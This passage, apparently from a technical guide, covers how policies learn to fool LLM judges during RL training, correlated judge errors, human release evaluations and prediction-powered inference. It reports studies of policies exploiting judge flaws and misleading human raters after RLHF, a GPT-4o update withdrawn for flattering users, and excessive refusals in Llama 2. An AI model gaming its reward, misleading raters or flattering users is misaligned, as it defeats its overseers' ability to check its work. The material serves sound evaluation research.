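| OLMo-2 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% | 13 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% | 14 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% | 17 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% | 17 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% | 19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% | 23 |
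| Qwen2.5 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% | 49 |

Across all 12 combinations of policy and judge, average accuracy never rose by more than 4 points. When Wang rewarded correct answers directly, the larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the judge caused that policy's lack of progress. The smaller policy made no clear gain even with this direct reward.

The fooled share passed 30% within about 50 steps in every combination, while the final stage of Llama 2's training took 200 to 400 steps. Step counts are not directly comparable between projects, but a weekly or monthly human check could easily come after the damage is done.

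Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were fooled less in the end, with a correlation of −0.69. Size predicted this poorly across model families, as the three judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters ended with fooled shares of 37%, 67% and 85%. It is still unclear what determines how quickly a judge is fooled. The speed may depend on the gap in capability between judge and policy. Two comparisons Wang planned in advance gave evidence against this, but 12 combinations were too few to settle the question. The experiments covered one task, used no KL penalty and had two to four runs per combination. An AI model ran the computations and wrote the paper under Wang's direction, so an independent replication would be particularly useful.

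### Predicting the first flaw

Developers often test a judge by feeding it bad answers and counting how many it accepts. This shows which flaws exist, but a flaw affects training only if the policy sometimes produces the kind of answer that triggers it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two in a measure they call exposure:

exposure = responses per training step × share of responses with the pattern × share of those the judge accepts

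With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 2% of responses and passes the judge 60% of the time is rewarded about 3.1 times per step. A pattern that appears in 0.3% of responses and passes 95% of the time is rewarded only about 0.7 times per step, although the judge is more vulnerable to it.

The experiments testing this idea used seven judges and a Qwen2.5 policy with 1.5 billion parameters on maths problems, and the judges could see the correct answer. In 12 of the 36 main runs, the policy exploited a flaw. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the judge's acceptance rate alone identified that pattern in only 6. Six further runs were designed so that exposure and one of the two simpler measures gave different predictions, and the prediction from exposure was correct in all six.

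Only 19 of the original policy's 174,760 responses contained any of the 14 patterns, so the researchers had to plant them by fine-tuning the policy on examples that did. In three runs without planted patterns, no exploitation appeared within 300 steps. The results therefore show which flaw is exploited first when several are common enough to matter, but provide little evidence of how often exploitation happens in ordinary training.

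Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems, which the original policy solved about 17% of the time, and never on easy ones, which it solved 76% of the time. This happens because of how GRPO weights responses within a group. If the judge accepts only one response out of eight, that response gets a weight of about 2.5 in the update, whereas if it accepts six, each gets about 0.5. On hard problems, a bad answer that passes is often the only one rewarded, so training reinforces it strongly.

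A team can run this check before each round. It samples a few thousand responses to hard prompts, groups the odd ones, and multiplies each group's frequency by the rate at which the judge accepts it to get the group's exposure. Fixing the worst flaw is not enough, because in the four runs where Lyu and colleagues blocked one pattern, the policy exploited another. Exposure predicts only the first flaw the policy exploits, and in several runs a different pattern took over later.

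### Judges that fail together

An independent judge protects against overoptimization only if its errors differ from the training judge's. Anthropic trained two reward models on separate halves of the same comparison data, which kept them from sharing errors specific to one sample, but both still learned from the same raters' preferences. Meta's general reward model shared some training data with the models it was used to check. If both judges have learned that confident answers are usually better, training against one will also raise the other's score.

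Judges from different developers can share errors too. Zhou gave the answers from the maths experiment to models that had played no part in training. After training, the share of wrong answers that they accepted rose from 48% to 57% for a Llama judge, from 76% to 92% for a Gemma judge and from 57% to 77% for a larger Qwen judge. For a panel of three judges from different families, which accepted an answer only if all three did, the share still rose from 44% to 55%. The errors did not always transfer, however. Wang found that wrong answers that fooled the Qwen2.5 1.5B judge hardly affected a Llama judge, though those that fooled larger Qwen judges had some effect.

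Averaging several judges has the same limitation. If the judges' errors are equally large and have an average correlation of ρ, then J judges reduce noise only as well as

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent ones would. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, measured this for panels of reward models and found that four were worth about 1.5. In the formula, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8.

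They also prove that disagreement between judges can't reveal an error common to all of them. If every judge overrates confident answers by one point, the scores are the same as if those answers really were one point better. Only evidence from outside the panel can distinguish the two cases. High disagreement can even be reassuring, since it may mean that the judges' errors are independent and cancel when their scores are averaged.

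The measured benefits are modest. On 120 maths problems, using the average of five judges to choose among 32 responses found a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than using one judge (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). Averaging also greatly reduced how much the chosen response's score overstated its quality. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the judges clearly beat the plain average. The model writing the responses was very small and solved only 3% of the problems, so the figures may differ for stronger models. Afrin and Shihab also cite Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that ensembles help more when their members already differ before reward-model training begins.

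A team could make the ensemble the training target, but training then selects for outputs that exploit the errors its members share. Zhou tried this with the strict panel, and it did not solve the problem. It is better to keep at least one judge out of the reward. Using that judge to pick one checkpoint from eight also selects somewhat for outputs that exploit its errors, but far less than thousands of training updates would.

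For questions with definite answers, changing the judge's procedure worked much better than adding more judges. When Zhou made the judge commit to its own answer before using the policy's, it accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when it was merely told to recompute the solution. Using the commit-first judge as the reward in training did not raise the acceptance of wrong answers. But the judge must be able to solve the problems itself, and most chat requests have no single answer to compare.

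### When a gap should trigger a human check

None of these experiments establishes how large a gap between judges should worry a team. A workable rule needs both judges' scores on the same scale, such as win rates against fixed reference responses. The team can record the difference between the two win rates at a checkpoint that people have already examined, then track how it changes.

If the judges disagree on 30% of 584 prompts, the gap between their win rates has a standard error of about √(0.30/584), or 2.3 percentage points. The change in that gap between two checkpoints has a standard error of about 3.2 points if the errors are independent, so a change under about 6 points could be noise. With 2,000 prompts, the threshold falls to about 3.5 points.

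The gap between two judges' scores can also widen when nothing has gone wrong, because random mistakes shrink a real lead more when the judge is less accurate. If people prefer a new checkpoint on 60% of prompts, its measured win rate will be 55% with a judge that agrees with them 75% of the time and 53% with one that agrees 65% of the time.

Whether each judge's win rate is rising or falling is more informative than the size of the gap between them. If the training judge's win rate rises while the independent judge's falls by more than its margin of error, the team should pause the run and have people compare the latest checkpoint with an earlier one. If both are rising but the gap has grown by more than noise would explain, training can continue while people rate a random sample of perhaps 100 pairs. The team should also read some of the responses on which the judges disagree, but leave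 them out of the win rate estimate because they are not typical.

Teams should keep to their scheduled checks even when there is no gap between the judges' scores. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the training judge, the gold judge and GPT-4.1 all gave high scores to useless responses. Policies can also learn to mislead human raters, but a reader would quickly have recognised these responses as useless. Reading 50 random responses gives a 92% chance of seeing a pattern that appears in 5% of them, but only a 39% chance if it appears in 1%. A team can read that many for every checkpoint it carries forward, and can add a few hundred questions whose known answers are hidden from both judges. If the judges' scores rise on those questions while accuracy stays flat, the team has found the problem without waiting for a gap.

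## Designing the human evaluation of a release candidate

Automatic judges influence both the training and the selection of a release candidate. A study with human raters is the main evidence about the candidate that doesn't depend on those judges. Such studies are slow and hard to repeat, so the team should decide before any rating begins what it wants to claim, whom it will ask and how it will count the answers.

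### The claim and the comparison model

A team may want to show that users would prefer the candidate, or only that the candidate is no worse than the current model. To claim a preference, the team needs a 95% interval for the win rate that lies entirely above 50%. To claim that the candidate is no worse, the team first decides how large a loss it would accept, say two points, and then needs an interval entirely above 48%. The second claim is often enough when the candidate is cheaper to run or safer. A win rate of 49.5% with an interval from 45% to 54% supports neither claim, although teams are often tempted to read it as "no difference".

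*PresenceBench* (Arroyo Gallego, Ruiz Moreno and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chat models respond better when the system prompt describes how focused and steady the user is at that moment. Adding this description with a set of response rules cut the cost of a single-turn task by 22% to 47%. The researchers did not call this a gain in efficiency, because their study was too small to rule out a loss of correctness.

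The comparison model should usually be the current release, run with the settings users get. Beating a competitor is useful for advertising but doesn't show that the candidate should replace the current model.

### Prompts and blinding

The prompts should be new to the whole process, including training and any judge's choice of checkpoint. A random sample of recent user requests, including earlier turns of the conversation, best matches actual use. Carefully written prompts can be clearer and give more context than real requests. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of economically valuable skills, professionals wrote tasks based on their own work. Expert graders considered 89% of the tasks well specified, and models did worse on versions with less context.

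Matching the prompts to actual use can increase the number of ratings needed. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) finds that open-ended prompts shrink the margin between two models and so require more ratings, while prompts that bring out differences require fewer. A team could therefore collect fewer ratings by choosing prompts on which the models differ, but the win rate would then describe only those prompts. It is better to keep the main sample random and report any special sets separately.

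Raters should see the two responses in random order and without model names, but style can still reveal the source. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from files, but OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Two versions of one model are harder to tell apart, unless the new version has an obvious habit. The team can test the blinding by asking raters to guess which response came from the newer version, but raters may guess correctly just by assuming that the newer version wrote the better response.

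### The scale and ties

The simplest scale has three options: A is better, B is better, or they are about the same. A seven-point scale also records how strong the preference is, but people differ in what they call "much better", and a win rate doesn't use the extra detail. Separate ratings of correctness are more useful because they help explain the preference.

Checking a response for specific errors can change how a rater judges its overall quality. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had one group of crowdworkers check responses for a list of errors and then rate overall quality, while another group rated only quality. The first group's quality ratings were more closely related to the errors in almost every category. A team that wants to predict users' reactions should therefore collect preferences from people who haven't just worked through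 an error list.

Arroyo Gallego and colleagues went further and gave incorrect responses no credit for being preferred. This is sensible when a wrong answer is useless, but the result no longer measures preference alone.

Counting a tie as half a win keeps equal models at 50%. GDPval's headline figure instead adds ties to wins. The best model in the paper, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human professional's work in 47.6% of comparisons. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which estimates the economic value of AI systems per unit of energy, uses the same rule. Adding ties to wins can mislead a release decision, because if 30% of comparisons are ties and the rest split evenly, each of the two models "wins or ties" 65% of the time.

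### How many prompts

With one rating per prompt and no ties, a win rate near 50% on 4,000 prompts has a 95% margin of

1.96 × √(0.25/4,000) ≈ 1.5 percentage points

That is the precision of the result, but planning a study also requires its power, which is the probability of detecting a real lead of a given size. For a true win rate p and a two-sided test at the 5% level, 80% power needs about

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

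prompts. The 1.96 guards against mistaking noise for a lead, and the 0.84 guards against missing a real one. For 90% power, 1.28 replaces 0.84.

| True win rate | Prompts for 80% power | Prompts for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 | 6,560 |
| 53% | 2,180 | 2,910 |
| 55% | 780 | 1,050 |
| 60% | 190 | 260 |
| 65% | 85 | 113 |

With 2,500 comparisons, a true win rate of 52% is two standard errors above an even split, but the evaluation would detect it only about half the time, because the measured rate will fall below 52% as often as above it. With 4,000 comparisons, the chance of detecting it rises to about 72%.

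Halving the lead over 50% that an evaluation must detect roughly quadruples the number of prompts it needs. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of whether medical LLM judges favour their own answers, needed only about 114 observations to detect a 65% win rate with 90% power. New versions of a good chat model rarely win by that much. The team should plan for the smallest lead that would change its decision. If it would release only at 55% or above, collecting enough prompts to detect 52% is wasteful.

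Ties further increase the number of prompts needed. If 30% of comparisons are ties and the candidate wins 52% of the rest, the team needs 4,900 decided comparisons, or 7,000 prompts. The share of ties varies with the models and the instructions. It was 31.5% in Meta's comparison of Llama 2-Chat with ChatGPT, but 10% and 11% for two annotators in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026).

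Those two annotators' ratings also show how unreliable a small study can be. Both annotators compared a model with its trained successor on the same 150 prompts. Excluding ties, one split 77 to 58 and the other 82 to 51. Only the second split is statistically significant, so a team with one annotator could have reached either conclusion. The paper presents the comparison as an extra check, not as a study with enough prompts to settle the question.

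### One rating each for more prompts

Three ratings of one prompt provide less information than one rating each of three prompts, because they partly repeat each other. If a response contains an obvious mistake, all three raters will probably notice it, so the second and third votes add little. The formula for a panel of judges with correlated errors applies to people too: m ratings of one prompt are equivalent to m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independently rated prompts, where ρ is now the correlation between votes. For two closely matched models and no ties, ρ is about twice the agreement rate minus 1. OpenAI's InstructGPT labelers agreed 73% of the time, which gives a ρ of 0.46, so three ratings would be equivalent to 1.56 prompts. Collecting three ratings for each of 4,000 prompts gives a margin of about 1.2 points, compared with 0.9 if the same 12,000 ratings cover 12,000 prompts.

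This calculation averages the individual votes. Taking the majority vote on each prompt instead usually makes a lead look larger. If, on each prompt, 60% of people would prefer the candidate's response, a majority of three raters would prefer it about 65% of the time. The team should state which method it used.

Repeated ratings make sense when prompts are scarce. GDPval's public set has only 220 tasks, and each takes hours for a professional to complete. Patwardhan and colleagues sampled every model three times per task and had three experts grade each sample, which gave nine comparisons per task for each model. Repeated ratings also make sense when the goal is to study how preferences vary between people. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 ratings for each of 500 pairs of responses to 50 open-ended prompts for this purpose. Those 12,500 ratings would estimate a win rate poorly because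 they cover only 50 prompts.

Most release studies need only one rating per prompt, plus a second rating on a random fifth of the prompts to measure agreement. Arroyo Gallego and colleagues used this design.

The number of raters also affects the margin of error. Suppose personal taste, such as a dislike of long answers, moves each rater's average win rate up or down by five points. With ten raters and 4,000 prompts, this adds a standard error of 1.6 points, and the margin grows from 1.5 to 3.5 points. With 100 raters, the margin is 1.8 points. Arroyo Gallego and colleagues had only two raters and acknowledge that their intervals leave out this uncertainty.

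### Inter-rater agreement

The two PresenceBench raters both judged 120 pairs of responses without knowing which model or condition had produced them. Their agreement, measured by Gwet's AC2, was 0.959 on correctness, 0.884 on how well a response suited the user's state, and only 0.551 on which response was better overall.

Arroyo Gallego and colleagues suggest that many pairs were nearly tied. Two raters can both give each response a 5 for correctness and a 4 for suitability, yet pick different winners. If each rater has a 95% chance of picking the response that most people prefer, two raters agree 90.5% of the time. If the responses are so close that the chance is 60%, they agree only 52% of the time. Raters therefore agree least when comparing models of similar quality, and a release candidate is usually similar to the model it would replace.

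A study with low rater agreement can still be useful, but random disagreement shrinks a real lead, as a judge's random errors do, so the team needs more prompts. Extra ratings per prompt also become more valuable. If two raters agree 55% of the time, three ratings of one prompt give as much information as single ratings of 2.5 prompts, compared with 1.56 at the higher agreement rate.

The high AC2 for correctness also needs some caution, because average scores were between 4.7 and 5.0 out of 5 and AC2 stays high when nearly all ratings are the same. Suppose two raters each mark 95% of answers correct and agree on 92% of them. AC1, the two-category version of Gwet's statistic, would be 0.91, while Cohen's kappa would be only 0.16. Both are valid, but they correct for chance differently, and the low kappa reflects how rarely the raters agreed on which answers were incorrect. A report should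 include the raw agreement rate and the number of answers in each category alongside either statistic.

In GDPval, experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time, and an automatic grader based on GPT-5 agreed with them 65.7% of the time. The five-point gap is less reassuring than it looks because the measure gives half credit when one grader calls a tie and the other picks a winner. If a fifth of the experts' verdicts were ties, a grader that always called a tie would score 60%. Patwardhan and colleagues also excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader could not assess them reliably.

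The grader agreed with experts most often about the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell from a professional's. It agreed with them less about capable OpenAI models, which may reflect self-preference. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend expert comparison and offer the grader only as a faster, cheaper approximation. Agreement among automatic judges cannot replace expert comparison. In *Joules-to-GDP*, three smaller LLM judges agreed with one another on 72% to 77% of comparisons, but this does not show that an expert would have agreed with them.

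### Who should rate

The right raters depend on the faults that the team most needs to find.

| Raters | What they can detect | What they are likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd raters | Small differences in general preference | Factual errors, and faults that emerge over a long conversation |
| Domain experts | Mistakes and omissions in specialist work | Small differences, because each comparison is slow |
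| Internal testers who converse freely | Odd habits and faults for which nobody wrote a prompt | How common a fault is, and how outsiders would react |
| Live users in an A/B test | Effects on real requests over days or weeks | Errors that users can't recognise, and bad behaviour that they enjoy |

Crowd raters are a good choice for measuring the main win rate because a team can afford thousands of their judgments. Experts are better for judging work that a layperson can't check. The professionals who compared outputs for GDPval had at least four years' experience in their occupation and an average of 14. They spent more than an hour on each comparison. At that rate, nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks could take about 2,000 hours per model.

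Internal testers are good at finding problems because they can follow up on a strange answer, while someone rating a fixed pair of responses cannot. In the Llama 2 project, people talking to the models noticed excessive refusals that did not show up in average scores. However, testers usually know which model they are using and may want it to succeed, so their impressions can't replace a win rate from blind comparisons.

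An A/B test gives some users the candidate and the rest the current model, then compares measures such as how many return the next day. It captures whether a model is useful over a whole task, but each person sees only one version, so the comparison is less precise than if each person compared both. Detecting a difference of two percentage points in a rate near 50%, with 80% power, takes about 9,800 users in each group, which a popular product reaches quickly. The larger problem is that users' behaviour may not measure quality. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had done well in A/B tests but flattered users. The test also exposes people to the candidate before the team has decided it is ready, so it should come after the blind study.

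All raters except live users need training. A practice set with explained answers can show them how to handle common difficulties, such as a correct but rude response or two responses with different mistakes. After finding that raters had low agreement on preferences, Arroyo Gallego and colleagues plan to fix the rule for choosing between close responses and test raters on a calibration set before the next full study. Raters who fail factual questions should practise more or leave the study. Removing raters because their tastes differ from the majority's would only make the result look more certain than it is.

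### Errors that raters share

Raters can share biases, as automatic judges can. Hosking and colleagues measured one such bias by asking language models to answer in different tones. Crowdworkers then checked the responses for factual errors, and the researchers checked a subset themselves.

| Tone of the responses | Responses with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
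|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Highly assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive responses, while the crowdworkers found the fewest in them. The researchers knew what they were testing, so their judgments were not neutral, but this seems unlikely to explain such a large reversal.

Carelessness is also a poor explanation. In a related experiment by the same team, some pairs included a response to an entirely different prompt, and crowdworkers rated it lower more than 97% of the time. But they had little time for research. They earned £0.60 for checking each pair and a median of over £13 an hour, which implies that they typically spent less than three minutes looking for seven kinds of error in two responses.

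Measuring agreement between raters would not have exposed the problem, because two raters who both overlook an error agree with each other. In that related experiment, the crowdworkers' agreement on factual errors was 0.64 on Gwet's AC1, which most researchers would consider acceptable. Factual errors also had little influence on overall quality scores, which depended far more on whether the model had refused to answer.

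This work used models from 2023, and current ones probably make fewer factual errors on such tasks. That would reduce the damage but not the bias, and the remaining errors may be harder to find.

Training on human ratings could teach a model to sound right instead of being right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using programming problems and questions about long stories. Raters had three minutes to judge an answer about a story and ten to judge a program. After RLHF, the models were hardly more accurate, but raters accepted more of the wrong answers. For story questions, the share of wrong answers accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward model trained for that task, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with a general one. For programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

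Raters could run their own tests on the programs, but the trained model's incorrect programs often passed all of those tests. Training had rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem, which resembles how people with limited time check code. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the model misled raters far less often.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, cast doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary RLHF. They found that the reward models never saw the story. The policy saw an extract too short for it to work out the answer to about 87% of the questions, so it could only learn to be more persuasive, not more accurate.

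Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full story and used a newer base model that reasoned step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and there was no sign that the policy was exploiting the reward model. When they cut the stories short again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the exploitation did not return. The missing text therefore explains the poor accuracy, but the base model or its reasoning must also have contributed to the original result. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, though they found that about a third of the programming prompts had also lost text.

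Wen and colleagues' raters accepted many more wrong answers from the trained models, so training can produce text whose errors people miss in a quick check. It is still unknown how often a properly configured RLHF run does this. A release study should include some questions with known answers, so the team can compare how often raters accept wrong answers from each model.

### More time, references, tools and experts

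Giving raters more time may reduce their mistakes, but the evidence is indirect because neither Hosking and colleagues nor Wen and colleagues varied the time limit. More time alone may not be enough, since Wen and colleagues' raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540) and still made more mistakes.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked crowd raters to check 1,918 sentences from responses by the company's Gemini models. Single raters were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote of about five or six raters was right 80.6%. If their mistakes had been independent and every sentence equally hard, a majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time. The shortfall suggests that raters tended to get the same sentences wrong.

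An AI fact-checker with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time, but did worse than people on the 280 sentences where it was least confident. Jain and colleagues therefore tested how it could help people check those sentences, using different displays for different groups. Raters without help were right 69.3% of the time. Showing them search results and selected quotations raised this to 73.3%. The other displays did not improve accuracy significantly.

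Most displays that included the AI's verdict led people to trust it too much. Raters who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong. With only the search results and quotations, raters' accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right and did not fall when it was wrong. A release study can therefore give raters sources to consult but should hide any automatic judge's verdict, because otherwise the human ratings will partly repeat the judgments they are meant to check.

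Practice seems to have helped more. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of raters later, individual raters without help were right 82.7% of the time, though practice may not explain all of the improvement because the weaker raters may have dropped out. By then, search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing raters the AI's verdict and confidence made them less accurate. A tool that helped in one release study therefore needs to be tested again before it is used in the next one.

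Reference answers are useful when a correct answer exists, as in Han and colleagues' test of LLM judges. Most requests for advice or writing have no single correct answer, and giving raters a reference could lead them to penalise good responses that differ from it.

Experts find errors that other people miss, but even GDPval's experts often disagreed about which piece of work was better. Because experts are expensive, it is reasonable to have crowd raters judge preference on the full sample and have experts check a few hundred responses for errors. Separate results would show whether raters clearly prefer the candidate even though it makes more errors, which a single win rate would not show.

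### Fixing the analysis in advance

The final step before rating is to write down how the team will analyse the results. The reporting framework of Reuel and colleagues, based on a review of 52 papers, places preregistration, a pilot and scoring checks before the main run. A pilot of 100 to 200 prompts can reveal confusing instructions and help estimate the share of ties, the time per rating and the rate of agreement. The team should exclude the pilot results from the final sample, because it may change the instructions after seeing them.

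The plan should name one main result and the value it must reach. This result could be the win rate over the current release, with ties counted as half wins. The plan should also state the number of prompts, the reasons for excluding a rater or a response, and how the interval will be calculated. The calculation should account for repeated ratings of the same prompt and for differences between raters. If poor results on a subgroup, such as medical questions or a particular language, could block the release, the plan should name that subgroup and give it its own sample size.

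The plan also has to specify when rating stops. If the team checks the result five times at equal intervals and stops as soon as the difference is significant at the 5% level, two equally good models will appear to differ about 14% of the time. With ten checks, the figure is about 19%. To be able to stop early, the team can set a stricter threshold. With five checks, a significance level of about 1.6% at each check keeps the overall false positive rate at 5%.

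## Combining a few human ratings with many automatic ones

A team comparing two models can combine human ratings with an LLM judge's ratings into one estimate of the human win rate, with one confidence interval. A release study produces a few hundred or a few thousand human ratings, and an LLM judge could compare the same models on ten times as many prompts overnight. Teams usually report the two win rates side by side, as Meta did for Llama 2-Chat, and leave readers to decide how much weight to give each.

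### The corrected average

The judge compares the candidate with the current release on every prompt, and people rate a random subset of the same pairs. To estimate the judge's average error, the team subtracts its average verdict on that subset from the human average. The team then adds this difference to the judge's average for all the prompts.

Suppose the judge prefers the candidate on 57% of 2,000 prompts. People rate a random 400 of them and prefer the candidate on 53%, while the judge prefers it on 58% of the same 400. The judge is 5 points too generous on the subset, so the corrected estimate is 57 − 5 = 52%. As a formula, this is

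θ̂ = (1/N) Σ_all f_i + (1/n) Σ_rated (y_i − f_i)

where θ̂ is the estimated human win rate, N is the number of prompts and n is the number that people rated. The judge's verdict on prompt i is f_i, which is 1 if it prefers the candidate, 0 if it prefers the current release and 0.5 for a tie. The human verdict y_i uses the same scale.

Random sampling keeps this estimate unbiased, however poor the judge is. The judge's expected average on a random subset equals its average on all N prompts, so the two f terms cancel in expectation and leave the human average. If the judge always picks the longer response, that bias shifts both terms by the same expected amount and cancels even if the team doesn't know about it.

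A poor judge can still make the estimate noisier. If the judge and the raters agree on 73% of the 400 pairs, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 2.6 points, compared with 2.5 for the human ratings alone. For two closely matched models and no ties, the formula beats human ratings alone only when agreement exceeds 75%. *PPI++* (2023) solves this problem by giving the judge an adjustable weight λ:

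θ̂ = ȳ_rated + λ(f̄_all − f̄_rated)

Here ȳ and f̄ are average human and automatic verdicts. With λ = 1, this is the first formula rearranged. It starts from the human win rate and adjusts for luck in the choice of prompts. In the example, the judge scored the candidate slightly higher on the human-rated prompts than overall, which suggests those prompts slightly favoured it.

The best λ is the covariance of the human and automatic verdicts divided by the variance of the automatic ones, which is 0.46 in the example. The estimate becomes 52.5%, with a standard error of 2.3 points, about what 480 human ratings alone would give. If the judge's verdicts are unrelated to people's, λ is close to 0 and the estimate is close to the human average. *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) applies the same idea to testing whether a model meets a fixed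 requirement, and adjusts how much it relies on the judge as it gathers evidence of how reliable the judge is.

### How many human ratings a study needs

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, works out how many human ratings such a study needs. The paper mainly concerns medical uses of AI, where expert ratings are expensive. In its two-stage design, an LLM first rates all N items, then people rate each item with a probability π that the investigator chooses.

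Kim uses a doubly robust estimator, a method from missing-data research. It predicts every human rating from the LLM's rating, then corrects the predictions using the errors on the human-rated items, each weighted by 1/π, where π is the item's sampling probability. The estimator is valid if either the prediction model or the sampling probabilities are right, so it is valid even with bad predictions, because the investigator sets the probabilities. With the same π for every item, the calculation matches the first formula above, except that f_i is now the predicted human rating.

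The variance of the estimate is approximately

(σ²/N) × [1 + ((1 − π)/π)(1 − ρ²)]

where σ² is the variance of the human ratings and ρ is the correlation between the human ratings and the predictions. The 1 in the brackets gives the variance that would remain if people rated everything. The other term is the penalty for having people rate only some of the items, and it shrinks as the predictions improve.

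Let n* be the number of human ratings that a study without a judge would need. Setting the variance equal to σ²/n* and solving for n, the number needed with a judge, gives

n = n*(1 − ρ²) / (1 − ρ²n*/N)

In Kim's main example, n* is 200 and earlier data suggest that ρ² is about 0.7 (Kim writes R² for such an estimate). With 2,000 automatic ratings, n is 60/0.93, or 65 after rounding up. With 20,000, n is still 61. No number of automatic ratings can bring n below n*(1 − ρ²), which here is 200 × 0.3 = 60. Unlimited automatic ratings would determine the judge's average exactly, but only human ratings show how far that average is from the average human rating.

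Extra automatic ratings help least when the judge is weak. Kim compares how many human ratings are needed with 200 and with 400 automatic ones to match the precision of 100 human ratings alone. Doubling the automatic ratings lowers the number of human ratings needed from 33 to 25 if the judge's R² is 0.8, but only from 95 to 92 if it is 0.1.

An R² of 0.7 is high for preferences between chat responses. The table gives results from Kim's formula for two closely matched models at several rates of agreement between the judge and a single rater. Each rate is converted to ρ in the same way as agreement between two raters.

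| Agreement with a rater | ρ² | Human ratings needed to match 200, with 2,000 automatic ones | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.09 | 184 | 182 |
| 73% | 0.21 | 162 | 158 |
| 80% | 0.36 | 133 | 128 |
| 84% | 0.46 | 113 | 108 |
| 92% (Kim's example) | 0.70 | 65 | 60 |

Even the best possible judge would agree with raters like OpenAI's InstructGPT labelers only 73% to 84% of the time, so the most it could save is between a fifth and just under half of the human ratings. A judge with 65% agreement saves less than a tenth. Savings like those in Kim's example are more plausible when raters mark responses against clear criteria and rarely disagree.

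### Sending more human ratings where the judge is weak

A judge may predict people's ratings well for some kinds of request and badly for others. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and LLMs, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects of a conversation. If the judge's accuracy varies by category of request, the team can sample each category for human rating at a different rate.

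Kim's example has 1,000 items in two equal categories, with an R² of 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second. The target is again the precision of 200 human ratings. The design with the fewest human ratings samples 6.5% of the first category and 12.1% of the second, or 33 and 61 ratings, for a total of 94. A design that samples 30% of the first category and 9% of the second is just as precise but needs 195 ratings, because it puts most of them in the category where the judge already predicts human ratings well.

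If human ratings vary equally in both categories, the best sampling rate is proportional to √(1 − R²). The square roots in the example are 0.45 and 0.84, so the second category should be sampled at almost twice the rate of the first. The team must then correct each category separately and average the results, weighted by each category's share of all prompts. Pooling the 94 ratings would give the second category too much influence.

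The gain over equal sampling is fairly small. By Kim's formula, sampling both categories at the same rate would take 102 ratings instead of 94. Kim finds savings of up to 12.9% when the two R² values are 0.8 and 0.1, but barely 2% when they are 0.6 and 0.3. Most teams would lose little by using simple random sampling. Unequal sampling also leaves few ratings in the category where the judge seemed reliable, so if the judge has got worse there, 33 ratings may be too few to detect it.

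### Prediction-powered inference

The corrected average is a simple case of prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) for scientific data such as protein measurements and satellite images. This method gives valid confidence intervals without any assumptions about the model that supplies the predictions. In language research, Chaganty and colleagues (2018) had already used an essentially equivalent method to correct automatic metrics, but the metrics of the time improved efficiency by only about 10%.

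*AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on about 16,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons among 20 language models. It combined a small random sample of the human votes with GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on all the comparisons. To rank the models, it fitted a Bradley–Terry model and applied the correction to the loss function instead of to a win rate. A team could use the same approach to place several checkpoints on one scale.

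Adding GPT-4o-mini's ratings improved precision as much as collecting 20% to 25% more human votes would have. With other judges, the gain was 20% to 35%. A 25% gain corresponds to a ρ² of 0.2, which is close to the 73% row in the table.

Teams that score each response separately need a different correlation to estimate the saving. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) shows, for comparisons between two machine translation systems, that with many automatic scores the share of human ratings saved is about the squared correlation between the human and automatic *differences* in the systems' scores. A judge whose scores mainly reflect how hard the prompt is therefore saves few human ratings. In Landesberg's test of GPT-5, squaring the overall correlation suggests a saving of 22%, but squaring the correlation within prompts suggests only 7%. The 7% figure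 is the better guide for comparing two checkpoints.

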